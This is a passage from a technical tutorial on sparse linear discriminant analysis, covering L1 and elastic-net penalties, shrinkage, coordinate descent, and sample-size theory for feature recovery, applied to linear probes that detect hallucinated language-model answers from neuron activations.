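The function λ|w_j| has slope λ to the right of zero and −λ to the left. At zero it has a corner, where it can balance any slope between −λ and λ. The weights that minimise the sparse discriminant objective therefore satisfy one of two conditions for each feature j:

- if w_j ≠ 0, then δ_j − (S_αw)_j = λ · sign(w_j)
- if w_j = 0, then |δ_j − (S_αw)_j| ≤ λ

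The term (S_αw)_j is the estimated within-class covariance between feature j and the probe's score. LDA without an L1 penalty makes this covariance equal to the feature's mean difference for every feature. The L1 version allows a mismatch of up to λ, and a feature gets a nonzero weight only if the mismatch would exceed λ with that weight at zero. An L2 penalty has zero slope at a weight of zero, so a feature's weight is zero only if the mismatch is exactly zero.

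To turn the conditions into an algorithm, hold every weight except w_j fixed and write s_jl for the entries of S_α. Let

r_j = δ_j − Σ_{l≠j} s_jl w_l

This is the part of feature j's mean difference that the other features leave unexplained. As a function of w_j alone, the objective is ½s_jj w_j² − r_j w_j + λ|w_j| plus a constant, and its minimum is at

w_j = soft(r_j, λ)/s_jj, with soft(r, λ) = sign(r) · max(|r| − λ, 0)

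The soft-thresholding function moves r towards zero by λ and stops at zero. If r_j is 0.3 and λ is 0.5, the weight is exactly zero. If r_j is 0.7, the weight is 0.2/s_jj. (One of the update formulas that Mai, Yang and Zou print leaves out a division by s_jj and is right only for features with a variance of 1.)

Coordinate descent applies this update to one feature at a time. With the refinements that Friedman and colleagues recommend, it runs as follows:

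1. Compute δ and S_α from the training activations, and set all weights to zero.
2. Set λ to the largest |δ_j|, which is the lowest value at which all the weights are still zero.
3. Lower λ slightly, keeping the current weights as a starting point.
4. Go through the features in turn. For each one, compute r_j from the current weights of the others and replace w_j with soft(r_j, λ)/s_jj.
5. Repeat the updates for the features with non-zero weights until they settle, then go through all the features once more. If the set of non-zero weights has changed, repeat this step.
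6. Record the weights and go back to step 3, until λ reaches a chosen minimum.

Friedman and colleagues typically use 100 values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, down to a thousandth of the starting value. A researcher can then pick a value by cross-validation, or take the first one that gives the desired number of features.

The first feature to enter is the one with the largest mean difference. This is also true of L1 logistic regression if the features have the same scaling, because at zero weights the slope of the logistic loss along feature j has size (n₁n₀/n²)|δ_j|, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. After the first feature, correlations between features also affect which one enters next.

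The logistic version needs one more loop. At the current weights, the algorithm replaces the logistic loss with a quadratic approximation, which is a least-squares problem in which answer i has weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the target value

zᵢ = s(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − pᵢ)/(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

It solves this problem with the same soft-thresholding updates, recomputes the probabilities and repeats.

The algorithm needs little computation even with hundreds of thousands of neurons. A covariance matrix for the Llama model's 458,752 neurons would have about 210 billion entries, but the algorithm doesn't have to store it because it can compute r_j from the 50 activation vectors, with about 50 multiplications per feature. On a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 3,571 genes, Friedman and colleagues computed the fits for all 100 values of λ in under a second.

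### Two correlated features

Take the two features from the LDA example again, with within-class variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and assume that we know these values exactly. Without an L1 penalty or shrinkage, the weights are

w₁ = (δ₁ − 0.8δ₂)/0.36 and w₂ = (δ₂ − 0.8δ₁)/0.36

First let δ = (1, 0.8), so both features are higher on average in hallucinated answers. The second feature alone has an AUROC of 0.71, close to the first's 0.76, but the unpenalised weights are (1, 0). The second feature's mean difference is exactly what its correlation with the first would predict, so it adds no information to the first. An L1 penalty also leaves its weight at zero, because with w₁ = 1 − λ the unexplained part of its mean difference is 0.8 − 0.8(1 − λ) = 0.8λ, which is always below the threshold λ.

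Now let δ = (1, 0), as in the earlier example, where the second feature only cancels noise in the first. The weights are about (2.78, −2.22).

In this case, an L1 penalty removes the second feature once λ is large enough. While both weights are non-zero, the optimality conditions give w₂ = (1.8λ − 0.8)/0.36, which reaches zero at λ = 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.44. Shrinkage lowers this threshold. With α = ½, the variances stay at 1 but the correlation in S_α falls to 0.4, so the second weight reaches zero at λ = 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.29. The table gives the weights for δ = (1, 0) and the AUROC of each pair when the true correlation is 0.8.

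| λ | Weights, α = 0 | AUROC | Weights, α = ½ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.78, −2.22) | 0.88 | (1.19, −0.48) | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | (1.78, −1.22) | 0.88 | (0.86, −0.14) | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | (0.78, −0.22) | 0.81 | (0.60, 0) | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | (0.50, 0) | 0.76 | (0.50, 0) | 0.76 |

Shrinkage can only hurt here because the true covariance is known. With 50 answers, the correlation would be an estimate, and shrinkage might help.

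The penalty also shrinks the weights of the features it keeps. In the row for λ = 0.4, the probe still uses both features, but the second contributes less than half of what it would without shrinkage. Refitting the two features without a penalty would bring AUROC back to 0.88. The relaxed lasso does this in full or in part, and *Elastic Net Regularization Paths for All Generalized Linear Models* describes a simplified version for glmnet. With few labels, a full refit also brings back some of the overfitting that the penalty was meant to prevent.

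Shrinkage has the opposite effect in the first case. With δ = (1, 0.8) and α = ½, using S_α underestimates how much of the second feature's difference the first accounts for. The second feature, which the true covariance excludes at every λ, is now selected once λ falls below 0.67. So more shrinkage makes the selected features follow the mean differences more closely. At α = 0.98, the Ledoit–Wolf value from the earlier calculation for 50 answers and uncorrelated features, a noise-cancelling feature like the one in the second case would be selected only once λ fell below 0.016.

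Mai, Zou and Yuan define the signal set as the features whose averages differ between the classes, and the discriminative set as those with non-zero weights in the best possible linear rule. In their example, 25 features each have variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. If five features have a mean difference of 1 and the other 20 have none, all 25 are discriminative, with weights of about 1.62 for the five and about −0.38 for the others. If the five have a mean difference of 3 and the others 2.5, all 25 are signals but only the five are discriminative.

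This limits what anyone can conclude from a sparse probe's list of features, even if its weights are exactly right. Suppose the first of our two features responds to both hallucination and answer length, and the second responds only to length. The probe would subtract the second to correct the first for length. Someone who saw only the second feature's negative weight might conclude that long answers are less likely to be hallucinated, when length is unrelated to the label. Conversely, a neuron may respond strongly to hallucination but be missing from the list because it duplicates one that is on it. It therefore helps to report each feature's own mean difference or AUROC next to its weight.

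The same applies to L1 logistic regression, which aims at the LDA weights if the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances.

### The family of sparse discriminant rules

Statisticians developed most sparse discriminant rules for gene-expression data, which typically cover a few dozen patients and several thousand genes. The rules differ mainly in how they treat correlations between features and in whether they choose the features before, while or after correcting for those correlations.

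Nearest shrunken centroids, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2002, ignores correlations. It divides each feature's mean difference by its within-class standard deviation σ̂_j and soft-thresholds the result. With two classes of equal size, the weights are

w_j = soft(δ_j/σ̂_j, λ)/σ̂_j

Nearest shrunken centroids keeps or drops each feature separately, so it is suited to finding all the features that carry signal. *Nearest shrunken centroids via alternative genewise shrinkages* writes the method as a penalised least-squares problem and replaces the L1 penalty with alternatives such as SCAD, which shrinks large differences between class means and the overall mean less. In the paper's simulations with several classes, these alternatives gave better predictions and feature selection than the L1 penalty.

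Witten and Tibshirani's penalised LDA (2011) also assumes a diagonal covariance. It maximises the separation between the classes minus an L1 penalty, with the within-class variance of the score held to at most 1. Gaynanova and colleagues show that with two classes this amounts to keeping the features whose t-statistics exceed a threshold. They also found that as λ rises, the solution can jump from many features straight to none, so the rule sometimes can't select a small set. This can happen because the separation grows with the square of the weights but the penalty only in proportion to them, which makes the problem non-convex. For example, with two uncorrelated features of equal variance, the rule can select the first alone only if the second's mean difference is at most half the first's. The convex objective ½wᵀS_αw − δᵀw + λ‖w‖₁ can select the first alone whenever the second's mean difference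 is smaller.

Ignoring correlations does more harm when few features carry signal. Gaynanova and colleagues consider p features with the same positive correlation ρ between every pair, where r features have the same mean difference between classes and the rest have none. The correlation makes the classes easier to separate if ρ is larger than (r − 1)/(p − 1). With eight such features among 4,096, any correlation above 0.002 is enough. This calculation assumes the covariance is known, so 50 labels may not be enough to achieve the full gain. Their own rule keeps Witten and Tibshirani's objective but replaces the diagonal covariance with one shrunk towards its diagonal. It is still hard to get very short feature lists from this rule.

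Guo, Hastie and Tibshirani's shrunken centroids regularised discriminant analysis (2007) accounts for correlations before selecting features. It blends the sample covariance with the identity, multiplies the class averages by the inverse of that blend and soft-thresholds the result. Because thresholding comes last, the method doesn't adjust the surviving weights for the loss of the others. *Feature selection in omics prediction problems using cat scores* (2009) criticises the method for lacking a clean way to select features, because the choice of its regularisation settings can have several optima.

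The remaining rules select features and correct for correlations together. Cai and Liu (2011), in *A Direct Estimation Approach to Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis*, start from the observation that LDA needs only the product Σ⁻¹δ, which has d entries, and not the roughly d²/2 entries of the inverse covariance. Their rule solves a linear programme:

minimise ‖w‖₁ subject to |δ_j − (Sw)_j| ≤ λ for every j

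Every solution of the L1 objective with α = 0 already satisfies these constraints, so the two methods are closely related. Without shrinkage, no weights satisfy the constraints when λ is very small, which is the same problem as the missing minimum.

Cai and Liu assume that the product of the inverse covariance and the mean difference is sparse or nearly so, which is weaker than assuming that each is sparse. If δ equals the first column of Σ, for example, the product is (1, 0, …, 0) however many features differ between the classes. The case δ = (1, 0.8) is the two-feature version. The method in *Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis by Thresholding for High Dimensional Data* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2011) sets small covariances and small mean differences to zero separately, so it needs both to be sparse. It does not aim for a short list of features and allows far more non-zero estimates than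 examples.

Mai, Zou and Yuan's approach is the easiest to run. In low dimensions, ordinary least squares on numerical class labels gives the LDA direction. They code the classes as −n/n₀ and n/n₁ (−2 and 2 for the 50 answers) and run a least-squares regression with an L1 penalty, which statisticians call the lasso. Any lasso software will do. The regression's own constant is generally not the best one for classification, so they replace it with

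b = −½(μ̂₁ + μ̂₀)ᵀw + (wᵀSw/δᵀw) log(n₁/n₀)

Mai, Yang and Zou later proved that, as λ varies, this regression produces the same directions as the L1 discriminant objective with α = 0. These directions also match those of a third rule, the regularised optimal affine discriminant of Fan and colleagues. A lasso on class labels is therefore a form of sparse LDA without shrinkage.

The two-feature cases show how the rules differ. The table lists the features each rule would keep with a small penalty if the variances and the correlation of 0.8 were known exactly.

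| Rule | Treatment of correlations | Kept for δ = (1, 0) | Kept for δ = (1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest shrunken centroids | ignores them | first | both |
| Witten–Tibshirani penalised LDA | ignores them | first | both |
| Guo–Hastie–Tibshirani, α = ½ | shrinks them, then thresholds | both | both |
| Cai–Liu linear programme | uses them in full | both | first |
| Mai–Zou–Yuan least squares | uses them in full | both | first |
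| L1 discriminant, α = ½ | shrinks them | both | both |

The first two rules show more directly which features differ between hallucinated and sound answers. For building the most accurate short detector, a fit that accounts for the correlations is better, provided there are enough labels to estimate them.

### The elastic net

An L1 penalty handles near-duplicate neurons badly. If two neurons have identical activations, any way of dividing one weight between them gives the same scores and, as long as both parts have the same sign, the same L1 penalty, so the data don't determine which neuron is selected. If the neurons are only nearly identical, Friedman and colleagues note, the lasso tends to pick one and ignore the other. Small differences in the sample can determine which one it picks. An L2 penalty divides the weight equally between identical neurons, because it sums the squared weights,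 and that sum is half as large for two weights of ½ as for a single weight of 1.

The elastic net, which Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2005, combines the two penalties:

λ[γ‖w‖₁ + ½(1 − γ)‖w‖₂²]

Here ‖w‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. The mixing parameter γ runs from 0 (only L2) to 1 (only L1). For least squares on features with a variance of 1, the coordinate update soft-thresholds by λγ and then divides by 1 + λ(1 − γ). The L1 part still produces exact zeros. The L2 part gives correlated features similar weights, so they tend to enter the model together.

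The L2 term also removes a limit on the number of features selected. A lasso needs at most n features, or 50 in the running example. Suppose a solution used more features than there are training answers. Several of its weights could then be changed together without changing any training score. In one of the two possible directions, this change would not raise the L1 penalty, and continuing until a weight reached zero would give an equally good solution with one feature fewer. With an L2 term, the same change can raise the total penalty, so the best solution may use more than n features. In the leukaemia data, the lasso could use at most 72 genes, a pure L2 penalty gave all 3,571 a weight, and the elastic net falls in between.

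The sparse discriminant with a shrunken covariance already contains an elastic net. Substituting S_α = (1 − α)S + αmI turns its quadratic term into

½(1 − α)wᵀSw + ½αm‖w‖₂²

and the second part is an L2 penalty. Two identical neurons therefore get identical weights at any α above zero. When Ledoit–Wolf supplies α, only λ remains to be tuned, whereas an elastic net usually needs cross-validation for both of its parameters.

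Sparse optimal scoring, another sparse form of LDA, includes both L1 and L2 penalties from the start. *Proximal Methods for Sparse Optimal Scoring and Discriminant Analysis* (2017) says that the L2 term can improve predictions compared with using L1 alone, but it also lengthens the list of selected features. Four near-identical neurons take longer to check than one, but listing them all gives a more accurate idea of how many neurons carry the information.

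### Rotating the features

Suppose we replace every activation vector x with Qx, where Q is a rotation matrix. For any weight vector w, the weights Qw give the same scores on the rotated activations, since (Qw)ᵀ(Qx) = wᵀx, and have the same L2 penalty, because rotation preserves length. Every candidate probe therefore has a counterpart with the same training loss and penalty, so the best probes before and after the rotation make identical predictions. The same is true of LDA with a covariance shrunk towards a scaled identity. Neither result holds if we rescale the features one by one after the rotation.

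Rotating the feature axes changes an L1 probe because rotation does not preserve the sum of the absolute weights. In the two-feature case with δ = (1, 0), no shrinkage and λ = 0.5, the probe on the original axes keeps only the first feature and has an AUROC of 0.76. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the features into (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and a mean difference of 0.71 each. With the same penalty, the probe now keeps both features, with weights of about 0.12 and 1.04, and has an AUROC of 0.88. The two probes rank new answers differently even though the data, the method and λ are the same.

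Simon and Tibshirani (2011), in *Discriminant Analysis with Adaptively Pooled Covariance*, draw this contrast between their L1 method and an older form of regularised discriminant analysis whose predictions don't depend on the basis. They say that their method, like all sparse signal processing, relies on the belief that the basis is good. This belief has more support for neurons than for residual-stream coordinates. A researcher can check it by rotating the activations at random before fitting. If an L1 probe does just as well on the rotated activations and selects about as many coordinates, the original basis was no better than a random one, and there is little point in trying to interpret the coordinates selected from it.

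### Rescaling the features

A feature's units also affect whether the probe selects it. If we multiply a feature by 10, the probe needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect, so the L1 penalty on that weight is a tenth as large. In the two-feature case with δ = (1, 0) and no shrinkage, the second weight reaches zero at λ ≈ 0.44. If we double the second feature, its weight reaches zero at λ ≈ 0.62, and if we halve it, at λ ≈ 0.29. Unpenalised LDA would make the same predictions in all three cases. An L2 probe's predictions would change, but both its weights would stay nonzero.

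On raw activations, an L1 penalty favours features with large values, because they can have the same effect with smaller weights, which are penalised less. The few residual-stream coordinates with abnormally large values could be selected partly for this reason.

The usual remedy is to divide every feature by its standard deviation. Friedman and colleagues assume features standardised over the whole training set, while Witten and Tibshirani's penalty multiplies each weight by the within-class standard deviation, which has a similar effect. The two choices differ for the most informative features, because a difference between class means adds to the overall variance but not to the within-class variance. With classes of equal size, a feature whose class means lie two within-class standard deviations apart has an overall variance twice its within-class variance, so standardising over the whole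 set penalises its weight about 1.4 times as much as within-class scaling does. glmnet also accepts a separate penalty for each feature, which has the same effect on the selection as changing the feature's units.

Standardisation can exaggerate rare activations of features that are usually zero, such as SAE latents. If a latent is active in only one of the 50 training answers, its standard deviation is 0.14 times its value in that answer. After standardisation, that answer lies seven standard deviations above the mean on this feature, and the other 49 lie just below it. A probe can then fit that one answer's label by giving the latent a small weight, which adds little to the L1 penalty. Dropping latents that are active in too few training answers before fitting can help prevent this, but it may also remove a rare latent that is relevant.

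## How many labelled examples are needed to find the right features?

Fifty labelled answers may be enough to train an accurate sparse probe, but they are usually too few to identify the relevant features. Under idealised conditions, selecting ten relevant features out of 4,096 with an L1 penalty takes roughly 180 examples. If irrelevant features correlate strongly enough with the relevant ones, the penalty will select some wrong ones no matter how many examples there are.

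### Accuracy without the right features

Let δ and Σ now stand for the true mean difference and within-class covariance, and let w* = Σ⁻¹δ be the weights of the best linear rule. The features with non-zero weights in w* form the true support, which Mai, Zou and Yuan call the discriminative set. A probe predicts well if its scores separate new answers almost as well as the scores from w* do. It recovers the true support if it gives non-zero weights to exactly the features in that set.

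Predicting well is much easier than finding the right features, because many sets of weights give nearly the same scores. A correlated feature can replace a missing one, and an irrelevant feature with a small weight adds only a little noise.

Cai and Liu ran a simulation with 200 training examples per class. Ten features had a mean difference of 1, neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.8, and the true support had 11 features. With 100 to 800 features in total, their linear programme selected 22 to 26 on average, about eight of them in the true support. So it missed about three relevant features, and most of those it selected were irrelevant. Its error rate was nevertheless 19 to 20%, against a best possible rate of about 16.5%.

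They also trained the rule on gene-expression data from 32 tissue samples of two kinds of lung cancer, and it classified all 149 test samples correctly. It gave non-zero weights to 369 of 3,000 genes, but a perfect test score is no reason to think that all 369 matter.

### Chance differences and accumulated noise

Suppose that all 4,096 features are independent noise, with a variance of 1 and the same average in both classes. With 25 answers per class, each estimated mean difference has a standard error of √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.28. The largest of the 4,096 estimated differences is typically about 3.8 standard errors from zero, so the best-looking feature appears to separate the classes by about 1.1 standard deviations. Its AUROC on the training answers would be about 0.78. A genuine feature with a mean difference of 1 has an AUROC of 0.76, so the best noise feature would look slightly better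 on the training answers, even though its AUROC on new answers would be 0.5.

Suppose ten of the features are genuine, each with a mean difference of 1. If we keep every feature whose estimated difference is larger than 1 in absolute size, we can expect to keep five of the ten, because each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the true value. We would also keep one or two noise features. If we used the Llama model's 458,752 neurons instead of the 4,096 coordinates, the same cut-off would keep nearly 190 noise neurons.

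Keeping everything is worse. The mean-difference probe gives feature j the weight δ_j plus an error with variance 4/n. The gap between the average scores of the two classes is then about s, the number of genuine features, while the variance of the score within a class is about

s + 4d/n

For s = 10, d = 4,096 and n = 50, this is 10 + 328, so the classes lie only 0.54 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is about 0.65. A probe on the ten genuine features alone would reach 0.98. The short list from the cut-off would typically reach about 0.92, even though it has only five of the genuine features and one or two false ones.

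Statisticians call this noise accumulation. To limit it, *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) proposed selecting a subset of the features first. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) explains that this helps because the signal stops growing once the rule includes the s useful features, while the penalty for using all d features grows with √d.

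Many weak features can be as damaging as pure noise. For example, if each relevant feature has a mean difference of 0.2, the standard error of 0.28 is larger than that difference, so the weights on these features are mostly error.

A perfect covariance estimate would not fix this. The squared distance between the class means, adjusted for the covariance, is D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. With equal classes, the best possible error rate is Φ(−D/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Shao and colleagues proved that when d grows faster than n, LDA with the true covariance approaches chance performance if D² becomes small compared with √(d/n). In the running example √(d/n) is about 9, so D² must be well above 9 for a dense probe to do well. Ten independent features with a difference of 1 give a D² of only 10, which explains the mediocre AUROC of 0.65.

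This calculation assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction. Real activations can be easier to probe. Sadeghi and Becker's shrunken probes, for example, were highly accurate even with fewer examples than dimensions.

### The price of using correlations

Correlations between features also have to be estimated, and it can be better to ignore them. *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) studies the independence rule, which is LDA with every covariance between features set to zero. It proves that under broad conditions this rule greatly outperforms ordinary LDA when the number of features grows faster than the number of examples.

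However, the comparison is with LDA that uses a pseudo-inverse, and it predates the L1 methods. Cai and Liu's simulations include all three. The table gives average error rates in per cent with 400 training examples. In the first three rows, every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5. In the last three, the correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring features and falls as features get further apart.

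| Correlations | d | Cai–Liu rule | Independence rule | LDA, pseudo-inverse | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100 | 2.4 | 21.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| All pairs | 400 | 2.3 | 32.1 | 42.0 | 1.4 |
| All pairs | 800 | 2.5 | 39.6 | 17.2 | 1.3 |
| Neighbours | 100 | 18.9 | 25.7 | 22.6 | 16.6 |
| Neighbours | 400 | 19.6 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 16.4 |
| Neighbours | 800 | 19.9 | 29.7 | 34.4 | 16.6 |

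The independence rule beats LDA in the last two rows, as expected from the theory. But when all pairs correlate, it loses to LDA at 800 features, and the Cai–Liu rule beats both everywhere. LDA does worst at 400 features, where the number of features equals the number of examples and the smallest eigenvalues of the sample covariance are close to zero.

With 50 labels instead of 400, the case for ignoring most correlations is stronger, and heavy shrinkage does this automatically.

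### Why irrelevant features cost so little under L1

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that the number of examples L1 logistic regression needs to predict well grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. For rotation-invariant methods, such as logistic regression with an L2 penalty, he proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed that grows in proportion to the number of irrelevant features.

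To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose a single feature determines the label. Twelve well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one feature among 4,096, and 19 can identify one among 458,752. A rotation-invariant method can't use the fact that the answer lies along an axis. It has to search all directions in d-dimensional space, and specifying one takes d − 1 numbers.

Ng's lower bound describes the worst case. An L2 probe can need far fewer than d examples when activations vary a lot along the relevant direction. His logarithmic upper bound holds only when few of the given features matter. It may therefore not apply to probes on residual-stream coordinates, because nothing in the architecture makes those coordinates align with concepts.

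Cai and Liu give a more detailed result for their sparse discriminant. The amount by which its error rate exceeds the best possible one, as a fraction of the best possible one, is at most of the order of

(‖w*‖₁D + ‖w*‖₁²) · √(log d / n)

where the logarithm is natural. They assume that:

- the activations in both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, although they extend the result to some distributions with heavier tails
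- the classes have similar numbers of examples, and n is at least log d
- no feature has an extremely large variance, and the classes are not almost identical
- the whole expression is small, so the best weights must be concentrated on a few features or at least have a small absolute sum

With 50 labels, the last factor is 0.41 for 4,096 features and 0.51 for all 458,752 neurons, so multiplying the number of features by 112 raises the bound by only a quarter. Reducing the factor to 0.13 for 4,096 features takes 500 labels.

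The first factor, which is easier to overlook, is 2 for a single relevant feature with a mean difference of 1. In the earlier example where a second feature cancels noise in the first, the best weights are (2.78, −2.22) and the factor is about 33. The theorem leaves out a constant, so these numbers can't be converted into error rates, but they suggest that a probe needs many more labels to learn large weights that cancel each other than to learn a single relevant feature.

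### How many examples the true support takes

Finding the exact support has a sharper threshold. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, studied the lasso when the features are independent Gaussians and the outcome is a weighted sum of s of them plus noise. As the problem grows, the chance of recovering the support goes to one if n is above

2s·log(d − s) + s + 1

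and to zero if n is below it, whatever the strength of the penalty. In his simulations with 128 to 512 features, the success rate rose quickly from zero around this value, and more abruptly in larger problems.

For ten relevant features among 4,096, the formula gives 20 × 8.32 + 11, or roughly 180 examples. For 100 relevant features, it gives about 1,760. The table also includes the width of a smaller Llama Scope autoencoder and the total number of neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

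| Features given to the probe | 2 relevant | 10 relevant | 100 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 residual-stream coordinates | 36 | 177 | 1,760 |
| 32,768 SAE latents | 45 | 219 | 2,180 |
| 458,752 neurons | 55 | 272 | 2,708 |

The number of examples needed depends far more on the number of relevant features than on the number of candidates. Under the formula, 50 examples are enough to find two relevant features among 4,096 candidates, but not three. Finding ten relevant features would take about 100 examples even if prior knowledge narrowed the candidates to 100.

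A probe predicts a yes-or-no label, so Wainwright's numbers are only a guide. Kolar and Liu (2013), in *Optimal Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Discriminant Analysis*, proved that Mai, Zou and Yuan's sparse discriminant follows the same pattern. It recovers the support with high probability if n is at least

K · π₁π₀ · (v/e) · s · log((d − s) log n)

Here π₁ and π₀ are the class shares, as before, and K is an unspecified constant. v is the largest variance left in any irrelevant feature after predicting it from the relevant ones. e is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance among the relevant features, which is close to zero if two of them are near-duplicates. The original proof by Mai, Zou and Yuan required n to grow faster than s² log d. *Optimal Variable Selection in Multi-Group Sparse Discriminant Analysis* (Gaynanova and Kolar, 2014) extended the newer result to several classes,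 where the required number of examples grows in proportion to the number of classes minus one. Separating sound answers from two kinds of hallucination would take about twice as many examples as a single yes-or-no label.

All these results also require every relevant feature to have a large enough weight. Kolar and Liu derived a limit that applies to any method. For ten relevant features among 4,096 independent ones and 50 balanced examples, the limit is a mean difference of about 0.58 standard deviations. If the relevant differences can be smaller than that, no method is reliable in every case.

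For strong independent features, ranking by estimated mean difference needs fewer examples than the lasso. The ranking finds all ten relevant features once the smallest estimated difference among them exceeds the largest that chance produces among the irrelevant ones. By the same reasoning as in the pure-noise calculation, this becomes likely at about 115 examples if each true difference is 1, and at about 30 if each is 2. Wainwright's threshold is therefore a limit on the lasso, and a probe that ignores correlations can succeed with fewer examples when the features are uncorrelated. Kolar and Liu note a similar gap when the signals are strong, where their lower limit on the number of examples grows with log d, while their guarantee for the sparse discriminant requires s log d.

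### When more labels do not help

An L1 penalty can select the wrong features even with unlimited data. Call the true support T. For each irrelevant feature j, consider the coefficients that best predict it from the features in T. Flip the sign of each coefficient whose feature has a negative weight in w*, and add them up. The irrepresentable condition is that this sum lies strictly between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant feature:

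|Σ_jT Σ_TT⁻¹ sign(w*_T)| < 1

Kolar and Liu proved that the condition is almost necessary. If the absolute value of the sum is larger than 1 for any irrelevant feature, the sparse discriminant can't recover the relevant features and the signs of their weights, even when it uses the true means and covariance.

A relevant and an irrelevant feature with a correlation of 0.8 satisfy the condition, because the sum is 0.8. This is why the L1 discriminant never selected the second feature in the earlier case with δ = (1, 0.8) and no shrinkage.

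Three features are enough to break it. Suppose that one neuron responds to invented dates and another to invented names, that the two are uncorrelated, and that each has a weight of 1 in the best rule. A third neuron has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them and a weight of zero. The sum is now 1.2, so the condition fails. The third neuron also has the largest mean difference, 1.2 compared with 1 for the other two, so it enters first as the penalty falls. With the true covariance, the L1 discriminant gives these results:

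| λ | Weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.84 |
| 0.35 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.25) | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.80 |

The third neuron keeps a positive weight at every λ between 0 and 1.2, and from 0.7 upwards it is the only neuron selected. The AUROC hardly drops, however, so testing on new answers would do little to reveal that the list of selected neurons is wrong.

Whether the third neuron is the wrong choice depends on the purpose. It is the best single detector of the three, so someone who wants the shortest useful list might prefer it. But someone who uses the list to learn what distinguishes hallucinated answers would miss the separate signals for dates and names.

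An exhaustive search could avoid the problem. Kolar and Liu analysed a method that tries every set of s features and keeps the one that best separates the training classes. This method does not need the irrepresentable condition, and given enough data it would choose the first two neurons in the three-neuron example. But there are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten features out of 4,096, so Kolar and Liu treat the method only as a benchmark.

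Even when the condition holds, a small margin can increase the number of examples needed. Suppose every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5 and ten features are relevant, all with positive weights. The sum for each irrelevant feature is then 10/11, which leaves a margin of 1/11. The number of examples required by Wainwright's guarantee for correlated features grows with one over the square of the margin, a factor of 121 here. Kolar and Liu's simulations do not test this, because their irrelevant features are independent of the relevant ones.

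### What changes with real activations

Activations depart from the idealised setting because their features are correlated and they vary far more in some directions than in others. The cosines between LDA weights and activation patterns, reported earlier, were low. By the bound that links this cosine to the spread of variances, the largest variance must have been at least 42 times the smallest in a typical Llama 3.1 8B probe and 74 times in a typical Qwen 2.5 7B probe. Sampling noise may account for some of that spread.

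Much of the theory assumes that the largest eigenvalue of Σ stays below a fixed limit as d grows. Chen and Tang (2021), in *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure*, study data that violate this assumption. In their model, a few directions have very large variances, called spikes, and all the others share one small variance:

Σ = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + λ_r·u_r·u_rᵀ + σ²I

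Here u₁ to u_r are the directions of the spikes and λ₁ to λ_r are their extra variances. If 4,096 features each have a variance of 1 and a single direction accounts for 20% of the total, its eigenvalue is about 820. With twice as many features and the same share, the eigenvalue would be about 1,640. Chen and Tang did not test their model on language-model activations, but it is a more natural starting point for such data than assuming bounded eigenvalues.

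Large spikes do not necessarily make it harder to find the right features. The sample size required by Wainwright's guarantee for correlated features grows in proportion to the largest eigenvalue. With ten relevant features and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of 4,096, it would be more than 80 million examples. Kolar and Liu's requirement does not include the largest eigenvalue. They use the same equal-correlation pattern to show that this eigenvalue can grow without limit while the required sample size stays the same. Cai and Liu's error bound also allows for spikes, because it limits only the variance of each feature. In their simulation with equal correlations and 800 features, the largest eigenvalue was about 400, but the error rate was only 2.5%.

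Spikes do more damage to rules that ignore correlations. A few shared directions can add the same noise to thousands of features, and the independence rule has no way to subtract it. Chen and Tang's classifier removes it first:

1. Estimate the r directions with the largest variances from the training activations.
2. Use them to whiten the activations, which means transforming them so that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
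3. Keep the s whitened features with the largest mean differences.
4. Apply LDA to those features.

The error rate provably approaches the best possible one if s√(log d / n) goes to zero and the spikes are spread over many features. The large variances help because they make the spiked directions easy to estimate even when n is much smaller than d.

The proof assumes that only a few whitened features differ between the classes. The best weights on the original features can still be dense, which Chen and Tang consider an advantage. They cite the argument that sparse weights are implausible for some gene-expression data, where researchers believe all the genes play a role in a disease. A model might likewise spread the evidence for hallucination over thousands of neurons, and then there would be no small set of right features to find.

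The resulting detector is harder to interpret than an ordinary sparse probe, but interpreting it may still be possible. Under the spiked model, each whitened feature is a rescaled copy of one original feature with most of the contribution from the r shared directions removed. A person would have to understand s features and r directions, and each direction mixes thousands of features.

We can also make the weights sparse by choosing new axes. Chen and Tang describe a result by Hao and colleagues (2015) that, in the spiked model, if we know Σ and δ, we can rotate the features so that at most r + 1 of the best weights are non-zero. The new axes are the eigenvectors of the matrix Σ + cδδᵀ, where c is a constant. With the right c, this matrix is the overall covariance of the activations, which we could estimate from unlabelled text. But each new axis again mixes all the original features, so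 a short list of axes would be no easier to interpret.

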